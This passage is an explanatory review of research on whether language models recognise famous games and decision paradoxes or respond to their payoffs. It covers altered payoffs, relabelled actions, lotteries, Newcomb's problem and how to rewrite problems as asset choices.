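Changing the labels had a large effect on the three larger models, but removing the name had none. The smallest model, Llama-3-8B, showed the opposite pattern. It nearly always defected when the prompt named the game and cooperated much more without the name, although the labels and payoffs were the same. Its 51% cooperation rate without the name is an average over a few very different runs, but when the model always gave its most probable answer instead of sampling, removing the name raised the rate from 2% to 100%. Whether the name appears to matter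 therefore depends on which models a researcher tests.

Some of the choices models make under neutral labels may reflect confusion rather than real preferences. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 48 games with random payoffs and the labels Circle and Square, six of them social dilemmas like the prisoner's dilemma. In those six, the larger models cooperated in between 0% and 39% of rounds, far less than in the prisoner's dilemma itself. Good play doesn't fully explain the difference, because across all 48 games, Qwen2.5-72B's action frequencies came close to an equilibrium in only 42% of games, and Llama-3-70B's in none. A few comprehension questions, such as what each player earns if one picks Circle and the other Square, would help to detect confusion.

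The same researchers examined Llama-3-8B's internal activations with a *logit lens*. A *logit* is the score a model gives to a possible next token, and the lens calculates these scores after each layer, as if the network stopped there. Whenever the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", the probability of "Cooperate" rose to about 93–95% in the late layers, then fell to between 36% and 39% at the end. The late rise did not occur with "Circle" and "Square", so the action names clearly affect the computation. However, removing the game's name left the final probability nearly the same, even though it sharply changed the model's behaviour. The prompts used with the lens also left out the chat format of the real games and contained long invented histories, so the internal pattern explains the choices only in part.

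### Altered payoffs in the stag hunt and the ultimatum game

Researchers have worried for a few years that models respond to the story of a game more than to its incentives. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) credits Lorè and Heydari (2024) with finding that weaker models rely on superficial cues from the narrative. The 2026 experiment changed labels and payoffs separately in a 16-round game that the prompt never named. In the ordinary version, two cooperators got 4 points each per round and two defectors got 2 each, while a lone defector got 6 and a lone cooperator got 1. The label change kept these payoffs but used the action names from the stag hunt, in which players hunt a stag together or a hare alone. The payoff change used the stag hunt's payoffs, with 6 points each for two cooperators and 4 for a lone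 defector.

Two of the results tables have the wrong captions. The table captioned as the label change shows copies of the same model scoring 96 points each, but with the ordinary payoffs two copies can average at most 64 over 16 rounds. The table captioned as changing both labels and payoffs has totals of 64, so it must be the one in which only the labels changed. On this reading, relabelling made no difference to how Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B played against their own copies, since both scored the full 64 either way. When Mistral Large was given no special instructions to reason, its score fell from 61.4 to 52.6.

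Georgousis and colleagues take the scores of 96 with stag hunt payoffs as evidence that the stronger models respond to incentives. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 already cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, so they could reach 96 without responding to the new payoffs. The models that had defected are more informative. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking scored 32 against its copy in the prisoner's dilemma, the result of steady mutual defection. It averaged 68 and 96 in the two tables with stag hunt payoffs, so it did respond to the change. DeepSeek R1's average rose only from 36.8 to about 45, which could result from cooperation in one game out of five.

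Caution doesn't explain DeepSeek R1's choices well, because with these payoffs, cooperating earns an average of 3.5 points per round against an opponent equally likely to cooperate or defect, while defecting earns 3.

The ultimatum game allows a more precise test, because a responder's choices reveal a threshold. In the standard game, a responder who rejects an offer gets nothing, and people tend to reject offers below about a third of the total. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, changed the rule so that a responder who rejected an offer got 40 of the 100 points. A responder who follows the payoffs should now reject anything below 40, while one who reproduces the human pattern should accept 33 or 37. He gave twelve small open-weight models fixed offers between 10 and 50 points, because another copy of the model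 might never have made an offer between the two thresholds.

Only a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1 put its threshold in the right place, rejecting offers of up to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepting 40 and above. Qwen3-32B had no clear threshold in the ordinary game. Under the new rule it began to reject offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which earned it 7 and 3 points less than rejecting them would have. It had responded to the new reward for rejecting, but its threshold was where human responders usually put theirs. Bin Tareaf calls this a memorised boundary. That may be right, but only two of the offers fall between the human threshold and the profitable one, and with twelve models tested, one could match the human threshold by chance.

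Other models failed for reasons unrelated to memorization. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both rules, even an offer of 10 points when rejecting it would have earned it 40 points. It was probably not responding to the offers at all, though its overall rejection rate would make it look as if it were repeating memorized answers from the old game despite the new payoffs.

Bin Tareaf also asked the models, outside the games, to name the experiment from its instructions, which hardly anyone else has done. Their answers did not predict any of the behaviour he measured. This is only weak evidence that recognition has no effect, because a comparison across twelve models that differ in many other ways could easily miss an effect.

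### Cooperation under neutral labels

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, found that models often cooperate even when the prompt doesn't use the word "cooperate". They called the actions L and R, used the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and told the models only that the interaction would last several rounds. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B each chose L, the cooperative action, in all 50 first-round trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 41.

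L always stood for cooperation and came first in the prompt, so a preference for that letter or position may have raised these rates. But it can't explain the choices in later rounds. The researchers asked each model what it would do after every possible outcome of the previous round. GPT-4o always chose L after mutual cooperation and R after anything else. Claude Sonnet 4 chose R only when it had cooperated and the other player had defected.

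GPT-4o's pattern matches a strategy known in the literature as Grim, and Claude's matches one called Forgiver. A model could have learned such a strategy from published text and recognised from the payoffs alone where it applies. It could also have arrived at a simple rule of reciprocity without recalling anything. To test whether the strategies depended on the incentives, Pal and colleagues made defection steadily more attractive by raising x in the following payoffs. Each player got 10 points for mutual cooperation and x for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 10 + x and a lone cooperator got nothing.

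Claude used Forgiver for every x below 10, even at x = 9, where mutual cooperation is worth only one point more than mutual defection. It also used Forgiver when the chance of the game ending after each round rose to 50%. GPT-5 cooperated less as x grew and almost always defected at the highest values. So GPT-5 was weighing the payoffs to some extent, while Claude was applying a fixed rule, wherever that rule came from.

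In a further test, the models were told that the game had exactly ten rounds. When players know which round is the last, the standard theoretical solution is to defect in every round. None of the five models did this. Four cooperated to the end, and GPT-5 cooperated until the last round of every game, then defected. This weakens the idea that models automatically give the best-known theoretical answer, though they may still have been drawing on advice about repeated games, most of which favours cooperation.

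### Adding payoffs to a realistic story

The experiments so far make a famous game less recognisable, whereas *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts with realistic stories and makes the underlying game more explicit. GPT-5.1 wrote its 1,535 scenarios, which are based on risks from AI and don't name a game. One is a prisoner's dilemma played once, in which a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state faces the same choice. Both states are better off if both limit the weapons than if both race, but each does best by racing while the other holds back.

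In the 490 stories of this type, Claude Opus 4.5 reached mutual cooperation with a copy of itself 98% of the time, GPT-5.2 59%, Gemini 3 Pro 9% and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. The average over 15 models was 47%.

When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the stories, equilibrium play in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken rose by an average of 7.7 percentage points across 14 models. In Chicken, each side wants the other to give way, and both suffer most if neither does. The share of choices that gave the best total outcome fell by an average of 10.6 points. It fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models, but barely changed for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and rose for Grok 4.1 Fast. When the researchers removed the stories from the 490 prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, models chose the equilibrium 91% of the time on average.

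Recognition could explain this. A table of numbers looks like a game theory exercise, and the standard answer to a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is to defect. Cobben and colleagues suggest, more cautiously, that the numbers activate a more self-interested way of reasoning. The models may also have been responding to different information. In the weapons story, an arms race endangers people who aren't players, which gives a model a reason to cooperate if it weighs harm to others. A bare payoff table mentions only the players. Even when the prompt includes both the story and the table, the numbers may imply that the model's own score is what counts. Neither comparison keeps the information the same, which a test with reframed prompts must do.

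Advice about repeated games often favours cooperation, so retrieval can explain both the cooperation that Ong observed and the defection that Cobben and colleagues observed. This makes the retrieval explanation hard to refute by counting how often models cooperate under ordinary payoffs.

### A stored strategy or an instruction about conduct

A model may keep choosing "cooperate" when the payoffs no longer favour it for either of two reasons. Something in the prompt could trigger a strategy from the model's training text, which the model then applies without checking the payoffs. Or the model could be responding to the labels, treating "cooperate" as a hint about how to behave because the word sounds approving and "defect" sounds like betrayal. The second response doesn't depend on recognising a particular game, so it would distort measurements of preferences in newly invented games too,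 whereas retrieval from training text is mainly a problem with famous ones.

The exchange of payoffs alone can't separate the two accounts, since both predict that a model will stay with "cooperate". These tests can:

| Test | Retrieval predicts | Conduct predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the name, keep the labels | The choice may change | The choice stays the same |
| Keep the name, use X and Y | The stored strategy remains | The pull towards cooperation disappears |
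| Use approving and disapproving labels in an unknown game | The labels have little effect | The model favours the approving label |
| Make cooperation dominant in every round | The model may still defect in the last round | The model cooperates throughout |

Llama-3-8B's results give the clearest support for retrieval in the first of these tests. The model defected in 98% of rounds when the game was named, even though the other action had the approving label, and cooperated far more when the name was removed. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that its defection depends on recognising the game. They changed the description of the task at the same time, so removing the name may not have caused the whole change, but the conduct account doesn't explain why the model defected in the named game. It also can't easily explain why GPT-4o mistakenly replaced the prison sentences in the prompt with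 those of the textbook, since a preference for the word "cooperate" wouldn't lead a model to change the numbers.

Bin Tareaf's ten-round game, in the last row, also provides evidence. Cooperating was the dominant action in every round. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Defecting at the end is familiar from the ordinary game, where it gains points. Here it only lost points, and an approving label could not have encouraged it. Three of the ten models with usable data defected in the last round in this way.

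The conduct account has less direct support, because the evidence comes from explicit instructions, whereas a label is at most a hint. Pal and colleagues found that adding "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro defect almost always, even though the prompt already said that the reward was the total number of points. Adding "Be a saint" made four of the five models cooperate whatever the other player did.

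In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's tests, the larger models cooperated without the game's name when the choices were labelled "cooperate" and "defect", but no longer did so reliably when the labels were Circle and Square. The researchers describe the effect as triggered by words. This result fits retrieval as well as conduct, because "cooperate" and "defect" are almost as good a clue to the prisoner's dilemma as its name. The labels "stag" and "hare" don't separate the two accounts any better, because hunting the stag is the cooperative move in another famous game. The researchers also found the internal pattern in a version of the model without instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, which makes obedience a less likely explanation than an association learned from text.

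A better experiment would use words that imply approval without suggesting a known game. Bin Tareaf included a version like this, which described one action as acting fairly and the other as exploiting, but it kept the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. Randomly generated payoffs would remove that clue too.

So far, there is good evidence for retrieval in a few models but little for models in general. All the models tested now have successors. Neither Ong nor Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested a prompt that names the prisoner's dilemma but calls the actions X and Y, which would be the most useful condition to add. If a model retrieves its strategy, the name alone should be enough for it to do so, and swapping the payoffs would show whether the model matches the strategy to the right letter.

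## Testing recognition in lotteries and paradoxes: original against altered versions

Exchanging payoffs works well in games because a model may follow the meaning of a label like "cooperate" regardless of the payoffs. Lotteries rarely have labels like that, so researchers alter them in other ways, such as cutting a game short, changing an amount or moving the same probabilities into a new story. To interpret the results, they need to know both the answer most people give and the answer theorists call rational.

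### The Allais, Ellsberg and St. Petersburg problems

The Allais paradox consists of two choices between gambles. Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2024), in *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines*, use amounts from a 1979 experiment by Kahneman and Tversky:

| | Gamble A | Gamble B |
|---|---|---|
| **First choice** | 33% chance of $2,500 | 34% chance of $2,400 |
| **Second choice** | 33% chance of $2,500, 66% chance of $2,400, 1% chance of nothing | $2,400 for sure |

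The second choice adds a 66% chance of $2,400 to both gambles. If the utility of getting nothing is zero, the difference in expected utility is the same in both rows:

EU(A) − EU(B) = 0.33u($2,500) − 0.34u($2,400)

Expected utility theory therefore allows someone to pick A twice or B twice, but not to switch. Most people do switch, since 83% picked A in the first choice and only 18% in the second. Someone who cares only about expected value picks A both times, because its expected value is $9 higher.

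Kahneman and Tversky also found a *common ratio effect*. 20% of people preferred an 80% chance of $4,000 to a sure $3,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice divides both probabilities by four, so expected utility theory again requires the same choice both times.

In the Ellsberg paradox, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A person first chooses between a bet that pays $100 if a randomly drawn ball is red and one that pays $100 if it is yellow. She then chooses between betting on "red or black" and betting on "yellow or black". In the experiment that Nobandegani and colleagues cite, about 60% chose red and 72% chose "yellow or black", the two bets with known odds. No single set of beliefs supports both choices, because anyone who thinks red is more likely than yellow should also think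 "red or black" is more likely than "yellow or black". Economists call the preference for known odds *ambiguity aversion*.

In the St. Petersburg game, a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and if this happens on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars. Each possible toss adds 2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ = $1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. Yet few people would pay more than $20 to play, according to *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024). In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli proposed as an explanation that the utility of money grows with its logarithm. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025) shows that the expected utility of the prize is then 2 ln 2, the same as the utility of a sure $4.

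A model's answers to these problems are not enough to establish its preferences. A model that switches from A to B may be repeating a finding about people, and one that picks A twice may be repeating a worked solution. A bid of $10 for the St. Petersburg game fits both the human results and a rough version of Bernoulli's theory.

The human answers are also less settled than textbooks suggest. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) found that people's choices were as consistent with expected utility when probabilities were unknown as when they were known. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) cites a count in which 78% of 143 studies found evidence consistent with the common ratio effect, but notes that randomness alone can produce such evidence.

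That warning matters for language models because their answers vary from run to run. Suppose a model picks the riskier gamble with probability 1/(1 + e^(−kD)), where D is the gamble's advantage in expected utility and k is a constant. If it picks the 80% chance of $4,000 in 20% of runs, kD is about −1.39. Dividing both probabilities by four also divides D by four, so the model now picks the riskier gamble in 41% of runs, even though its preferences haven't changed. A rise from below 50% to above it would be better evidence of the effect, because D keeps its sign and this rule therefore can't produce such a rise.

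### Models' answers to the original wordings

Nobandegani and colleagues gave the Allais and Ellsberg problems to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It worked out the expected values, then picked A in both Allais choices and made the equivalent choices in the common ratio problem. In the Ellsberg problem it chose red and then "yellow or black", as most people do. It justified the second choice by saying that 60 winning balls gave it a higher chance than the alternative, which is wrong because "red or black" has more winning balls whenever fewer than 30 are yellow.

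Recognition could explain both results if GPT-4 recalled the solution to the Allais problem and the human answer to the Ellsberg problem. A simpler possibility is that GPT-4 calculated expected values in the Allais problem, which states every probability, and chose accordingly. The Ellsberg problem leaves some probabilities unstated, so the model needs another rule, and choosing the option with known odds is an obvious one.

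Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found the same division in a small, more recent model, Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on. It took a gamble almost exactly when the gamble's expected value exceeded the guaranteed amount, but it strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown one. That preference alone doesn't violate expected utility theory, since the model might have believed that the unknown odds were worse. The Ellsberg paradox requires a second choice that rules out that explanation.

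Bini and colleagues classified the answers of twelve older models as rational, human-like or neither. On six questions about preferences, the stronger models gave more human-like answers: Claude 3 Opus gave the human answer to four and its predecessor Claude 2 to one. On ten questions about beliefs, the stronger models were more rational. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly and Gemini 1.0 Pro only two. They suspect that training on human feedback made the models' preferences more human-like. Better recall of the literature could also explain the results, if writing on preferences mostly describes what people choose and writing on beliefs mostly gives the correct calculation.

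*Money Illusion in Large Language Models* (Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione, 2025) tested six models on questions from a 1997 study of money illusion, the tendency to ignore inflation. Some models clearly recognised the source, as some answers named the effect and a few cited the study. Even so, the models didn't account for inflation consistently. In one question, Ann gets a 2% raise with no inflation and Barbara gets 5% with 4% inflation. Ann was doing better economically according to 98% of the models' answers, against 71% of people's. In another, a bookseller's profit is larger in dollars but no larger after inflation, yet his was the better deal according to 77% of the models' answers, against 87% of people's. The paper doesn't report how often models recognised each question, so the experiment can't show whether recognition explains the difference between the two results.

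### The St. Petersburg game with a limit of 20 tosses

In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on the original St. Petersburg game and four variants. Each model had to reply with only a dollar figure, and most had reasoning switched off. The researchers ran every prompt 30 times at a temperature of 0.7 and 10 times at 0 (temperature controls how random the answers are). They then took each model's median bid.

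In the original game, 26 of the 28 models made a finite bid at the higher temperature, and the median was $10. At temperature 0, 25 models made one, and the median was $20. People offer similarly modest sums.

One variant stopped the game after 20 tosses and paid 2²⁰ dollars, about $1.05 million, to a player who got no heads. Each of the 20 tosses on which the first head could land adds $1 to the expected value, and the run of 20 tails adds another $1, for a total of $21. Huang and colleagues classed 26 of the 28 models as bidding this expected value at the higher temperature and 25 at temperature 0. That category also included any infinite or impossible bids.

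This combination of bids violates dominance, because the original game never pays less than the short one and sometimes pays more. The two games pay the same if heads comes up within 20 tosses. Otherwise, the short game pays about $1.05 million and the original pays at least twice that. Nobody who prefers more money should therefore bid more for the short game. Since at least half of the finite bids for the original were $10 or less, at least 11 of the 28 models must have bid more for the short game.

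A player's doubts about whether anyone could pay the enormous prizes in the original game, though reasonable, explain very little of the gap. Even if she treats every prize after the twentieth toss as worthless, the game still has an expected value of $20.

Recognition is one explanation for the low bids. The original wording may lead a model to reproduce the amounts people pay, while the short game has no well-known answer, so the model calculates one. Alternatively, the model may bid the expected value whenever that is a usable number. Since an infinite expected value is not usable, the model would choose a cautious figure instead, which it could do even if the game were absent from its training data.

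Huang and colleagues also asked the models for the expected value before asking for a bid. In the original game, 23 of the 28 models still made finite bids at both temperatures. The low bids therefore don't depend on overlooking the infinite expected value, but that is consistent with both explanations. The choice of models doesn't help to separate the explanations either, because they left out models that couldn't work out the expected value of the St. Petersburg game. This favours models that know the game as well as models that calculate well.

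A less famous game with an infinite expected value would be a better test. Suppose a game continues with probability one third after each round, and pays 3ⁿ dollars if it ends in round n. Each possible round adds $2 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. If models bid about $10 for this game too, their low bids don't depend on recognizing the famous one. If they bid much larger or infinite sums, recognition becomes the better explanation for their low bids in the famous game.

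The other three variants kept the original game but added details about the player. When the prompt gave her $10,000 and 100 plays at a fixed price, 13 of the 28 models at the higher temperature bid $100 a play, the most she could afford. A player who pays that price gets her $10,000 back less than 3% of the time. When the prompt said that she had either $100 or $10,000, 13 models were classed as bidding the whole sum or an infinite one. When it gave her one of three jobs at different pay levels, only six models raised their bids with each increase in pay. In the first two of these variants, many models seem to have treated the numbers in the prompt as a limit and bid up to it.

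### The conjunction problem and the decision model Jev

Some famous problems have a correct answer, so errors are easier to identify. In Tversky and Kahneman's conjunction problem, Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who took part in antinuclear demonstrations. People often say she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This answer must be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

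In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave the problem to Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text. Jev was right in all 500 runs of the original and wrong in all 500 runs of an edited version about another person's job and activism. Its average confidence in the wrong answers was about 95%.

The researchers then wrote 30 more conjunction tasks, and the results make memorisation a less clear explanation than it first appears. Jev chose the wrong answer in 54% of 15,000 responses. It got nine of the tasks wrong every time and eleven right every time. In two tasks, changing the order of the options raised its accuracy from 0% to 100%.

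These results weaken the case for memorisation. If we picked two of the 30 tasks at random and called the first "the original", there would be an 11% chance that Jev always got the first right and the second wrong. Familiarity may still explain Jev's success with Linda, but the details of a task clearly matter a lot, and the edited version differed from the original in more than familiarity. Imperatrice and colleagues say they haven't established memorisation. Jev also kept a perfect score on adapted versions of three verbal trick questions.

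A test of gain and loss wording produced a stranger contrast. In the original version, describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability Jev gave to the risky option by an average of 34 points. In an edited version, it lowered that probability by 11 points. Jev's choices hardly changed, and it picked the certain option in all but 15 of 2,000 responses. A researcher who ran only one version would have reported a human-like framing effect or its opposite, depending on the version. Jev is one unusual model, and the original and edited versions ran at separate times, so we can't infer much about chatbots from either contrast.

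### Disguised and altered puzzles

In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested eight models from different companies, each with and without reasoning. The models were nearly perfect on classic probability paradoxes, with one exception. When the researchers told a different story with the same probabilities, accuracy fell by more than 20% on average, and the models without reasoning did worst. The comparison may understate how much recognition helps, because some of the stronger models still recognised the original paradox. It may also overstate it, because a longer and odder story can be harder to follow.

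One item was an altered version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car, and the host opens another door to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining door wins the car two times out of three. In the altered version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep that the contestant wants. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, chooses at random among the other doors that hide a sheep and reveals the ordinary one.

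The contestant should now stay. If she picked the valuable sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If she picked the car, he had a 50% chance of revealing it, and if she picked the ordinary sheep, he couldn't have revealed it. Her door therefore hides the valuable sheep with probability 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds. Several models still answered "switch". A mistake that matches the famous answer is better evidence of recall than a mistake in general, so researchers should record which wrong answer a model gives.

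Models also differ widely on altered problems. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), all nine models were less accurate on altered riddles than on genuine ones. Accuracy across both kinds ranged from 58.5% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Newcomb's problem with a smaller prize

In Newcomb's problem, a player sees one box containing $1,000 and a second, closed box. She can take both boxes or only the closed one. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected her to take only that one, and nothing if it expected her to take both. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both yields $1,000 more than taking it alone. But people who take only the closed box usually end up richer. Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational. In a 2020 survey, the largest group, about 39%, favoured taking both.

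The 2026 LessWrong post *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* describes an informal test of seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The prompt named Newcomb's problem without describing it and asked for each model's "personal" answer. All seven took only the closed box. The author then asked whether the answer would change if the closed box could hold $1,001 instead of $1 million.

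If the predictor is right with probability p, the average winnings with the smaller prize are:

- closed box only: 1,001p
- both boxes: 1,000p + 2,001(1 − p)

Taking only the closed box is better on average when p is above 99.95%. With the original $1 million, p only has to be slightly above 50%. DeepSeek assumed 99% accuracy, calculated average winnings of about $991 for one box and $1,010 for both, and switched to taking both. Kimi K2.5 also switched. Grok 4 reached similar figures but still took one box. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini 3 also took one box. Qwen3-Max declined to give a personal answer.

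The models that kept their answer may have been repeating a familiar position, but keeping it wasn't necessarily a mistake. The follow-up question didn't state the predictor's accuracy, and with a perfect predictor, taking one box still earns a dollar more. The models could also see their first answer, which may have encouraged them to stick to it. The prompt also named the problem, so the test can't show what they would choose without the name.

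There is some evidence that forum discussions influenced the models. A commenter on an earlier post, *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one-boxing*, pointed out that some models called the predictor "Omega", a name common on LessWrong but unusual among philosophers. This suggests that those models learned about the problem from LessWrong discussions, but doesn't show whether the discussions determined their choice.

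### Rules for a fair altered version

**Each problem needs several variants.** Five hundred runs of one edited prompt give a precise estimate for that prompt, but are weak evidence about edited prompts in general. Jev's results on the 30 extra tasks show how misleading a single variant can be. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) is a better example, with 149 variants of 25 logic puzzles, or about six for each. Researchers should fix the variants before testing any model on them. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), people editing famous puzzles were told to check that large models still gave the old answer, and to try another edit if they didn't. That is a good way to find failures, but the resulting failure rate is a poor estimate of how often models fail on altered puzzles in general.

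Editing a famous problem can also change its difficulty. Avena and colleagues left one puzzle out of their comparison because the disguised version required a different kind of effort. A more systematic approach is to invent an unfamiliar problem with the same structure and edit it in the same way. If accuracy falls from 95% to 60% on the famous problem and from 80% to 60% on the invented one, the edit itself probably accounts for about 20 points of the 35-point drop. The remaining 15 points are a better estimate of the effect of familiarity than the full 35.

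Changing one thing at a time makes it possible to tell which change affected a model's answers. *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024) contains a version of the Linda problem about Bob, an environmentalist who may work for a renewable energy company. This version changes the name, but it also uses a job that fits the description, unlike Linda's job as a bank teller. It also reverses the order of the options and asks which is more "possible" instead of more "probable". If a model does worse on Bob's version, any of these changes could be responsible.

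**Use a known correct answer where possible.** The research group Epoch AI describes a set of decision theory questions in which 407 have correct answers and 130 ask about attitudes, including Newcomb's problem, and only the 407 count towards a model's score. A small edit can often give a preference problem a correct answer too:

| Problem | Edit | Correct choice | Likely sign of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
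| Allais, second choice | Replace A's 1% chance of nothing with another 1% chance of $2,500 | A, which now never pays less than B | The sure $2,400 |
| Ellsberg, first bet | Say that 40 of the 60 other balls are yellow | Yellow | Red |
| St. Petersburg | Pay $2 whenever the first heads comes up | A bid of at most $2 | $10, $20 or infinity |
| Newcomb | Make the predictor decide by tossing a coin | Both boxes | The closed box only |

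These edited problems are easier than the originals, so difficulty is unlikely to explain a wrong answer. As with the stag hunt, a correct answer to an edited problem doesn't rule out that the model answered the original from memory.

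## Rewriting a problem as a market or asset choice

An altered problem tests whether a model uses the payoffs given in the prompt. Researchers use a reframed prompt to test how the model chooses when the payoffs stay the same but the familiar wording is gone. *Asset framing* reframes the options as investments, contracts or market prices. It suits economic problems because money and probabilities look natural in a financial setting. But financial words carry assumptions about ownership, timing and prudence, so an asset version can easily become a different problem.

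### What has to stay the same

| Hold fixed | How a market version can change it |
|---|---|
| Payoffs | A price, a fee or a delay changes what an option is worth |
| Probabilities | A "safe" bond might default, and a forecast is vaguer than a stated chance |
| Reference point | Buying a risky asset turns "win nothing" into "lose the price" |
| Number of plays | An asset suggests holding, reinvesting and buying more |
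| Information | Past prices replace known odds, or the prompt adds a goal such as profit |
| Who else is affected | A client, employer or trading partner now gains or loses |

A rewriting procedure that guards against these changes has five steps:

1. Write a payoff sheet for the original problem. It lists every outcome of every option with its probability, the time of payment and the effect on other people. It also records what the chooser has beforehand and how often the choice recurs.
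2. Write the market version from the sheet alone, so that phrases from the original don't slip in. Leave out words that praise or warn. Bin Tareaf counts even the labels "safer" and "riskier" as a change in what the model is told.
3. Give the market version to someone who hasn't seen the original, and have them fill in a blank payoff sheet. Revise the text until the two sheets match.
4. In separate runs, ask the tested model what it would receive in each case.
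5. Repeat the recognition test on the final text, with invented market problems as controls.

A model can recognise a problem by its payoff structure as well as its wording. This makes it important to check whether the model still recognises the rewritten problem, a step that is easy to skip when the new text about contracts and dividends looks nothing like a textbook. Suppose that, in fresh conversations, a model names the original problem in 90% of runs with the old wording and 85% with the new. The rewrite has barely reduced recognition, so an unchanged choice share is poor evidence that recognition doesn't matter.

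*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) presents the prisoner's dilemma as an investment game, partly to reduce bias toward answers that look cooperative. Two players each invest in "project green" or "project blue". Each player gets 5 points if both choose green and 3 if both choose blue. If only one chooses blue, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2. Before playing, the models answered quizzes on the rules.

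The payoffs have the right order, 7 > 5 > 3 > 2, but the wording could cause two problems. "Green" may suggest an environmental project, so experimenters should swap the colours between runs. Economists also use "investment game" to mean the trust game, in which one player sends money that grows on the way and the other decides how much to return, so the new wording could lead a model to recognise the wrong game.

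### A lottery rewritten as a contract

The first choice in the common ratio problem is between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000. A contract version could read:

> You may take one of two contracts at no cost. Each settles in cash today and then ends. Contract K pays $3,000. Contract M pays $4,000 with a probability of 80% and nothing with a probability of 20%. The issuer already holds enough money to pay either contract in full. You will get this offer once, and you cannot resell the contract. Which one do you take?

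The payoffs are the same as in the lottery. The chooser pays nothing and gets either $3,000 from K or an 80% chance of $4,000 from M, which has an expected value of 0.8 × $4,000 = $3,200. The other clauses rule out delayed payment, default, resale and a second purchase, which a reader might assume are possible with a contract but not with a lottery. For the second choice in the problem, only the probabilities change, to 25% for K's payment and 20% for M's.

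Those clauses make the text longer, and mentioning the issuer's money could itself make a model's choices reflect a risk of default. It helps to test a third version that adds the same assurances of certain payment without delay to the lottery wording. If the assurances alone shift the choice share, the contract didn't cause that shift.

A more natural financial story would give the chooser $3,000 and offer her a security that costs $3,000 and has an 80% chance of paying $4,000. The possible final amounts are the same as before, but relative to her starting $3,000, she now chooses between no change and a gamble that gains $1,000 or loses $3,000. This moves the reference point, as in Kahneman and Tversky's pair of questions about $1,000 and $2,000, so a model that refuses the security may be avoiding a loss. Describing the same security as having an expected return of 6.7% and a one-in-five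 chance of losing everything makes it sound even worse.

An equivalent version of the problem has to keep the original figures, $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. These are famous enough that a model could recognize the problem from them alone. The researcher can run both wordings again with the amounts cut by a tenth, to $2,700 and $3,600. A change that small should hardly affect anyone's attitude to risk, but it removes the exact match with the published problem.

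### Why return and volatility are not enough

Finance writers often summarise an asset by its expected return and its volatility, which is the standard deviation of the return, a measure of how far results typically fall from the average. It is tempting to convert a lottery in the same way. Consider two gambles:

- **A:** a 10% chance of $100, otherwise nothing.
- **B:** a 90% chance of $20 and a 10% chance of losing $80.

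Their means are equal:

mean of A = 0.1 × 100 = 10

mean of B = 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 80 = 10

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root:

variance of A = 0.1 × 90² + 0.9 × 10² = 900

variance of B = 0.9 × 10² + 0.1 × 90² = 900

Both gambles have a mean of $10 and a standard deviation of $30, so describing them by return and volatility makes them look identical. But A is like a free lottery ticket, with no possible loss, while B is like selling insurance, with a small steady income and an occasional large loss. Someone with $100 and logarithmic utility of wealth would value A the same as a sure gain of about $7.18, and B the same as a sure gain of about 31 cents.

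A model that accepts A as a lottery but rejects "an asset with an expected gain of $10 and a standard deviation of $30" may have treated the asset as something closer to B. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) describes assets by return and standard deviation to measure how models trade one against the other, but a rewritten lottery needs the full list of payoffs and probabilities.

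### Why holding an asset changes the gamble

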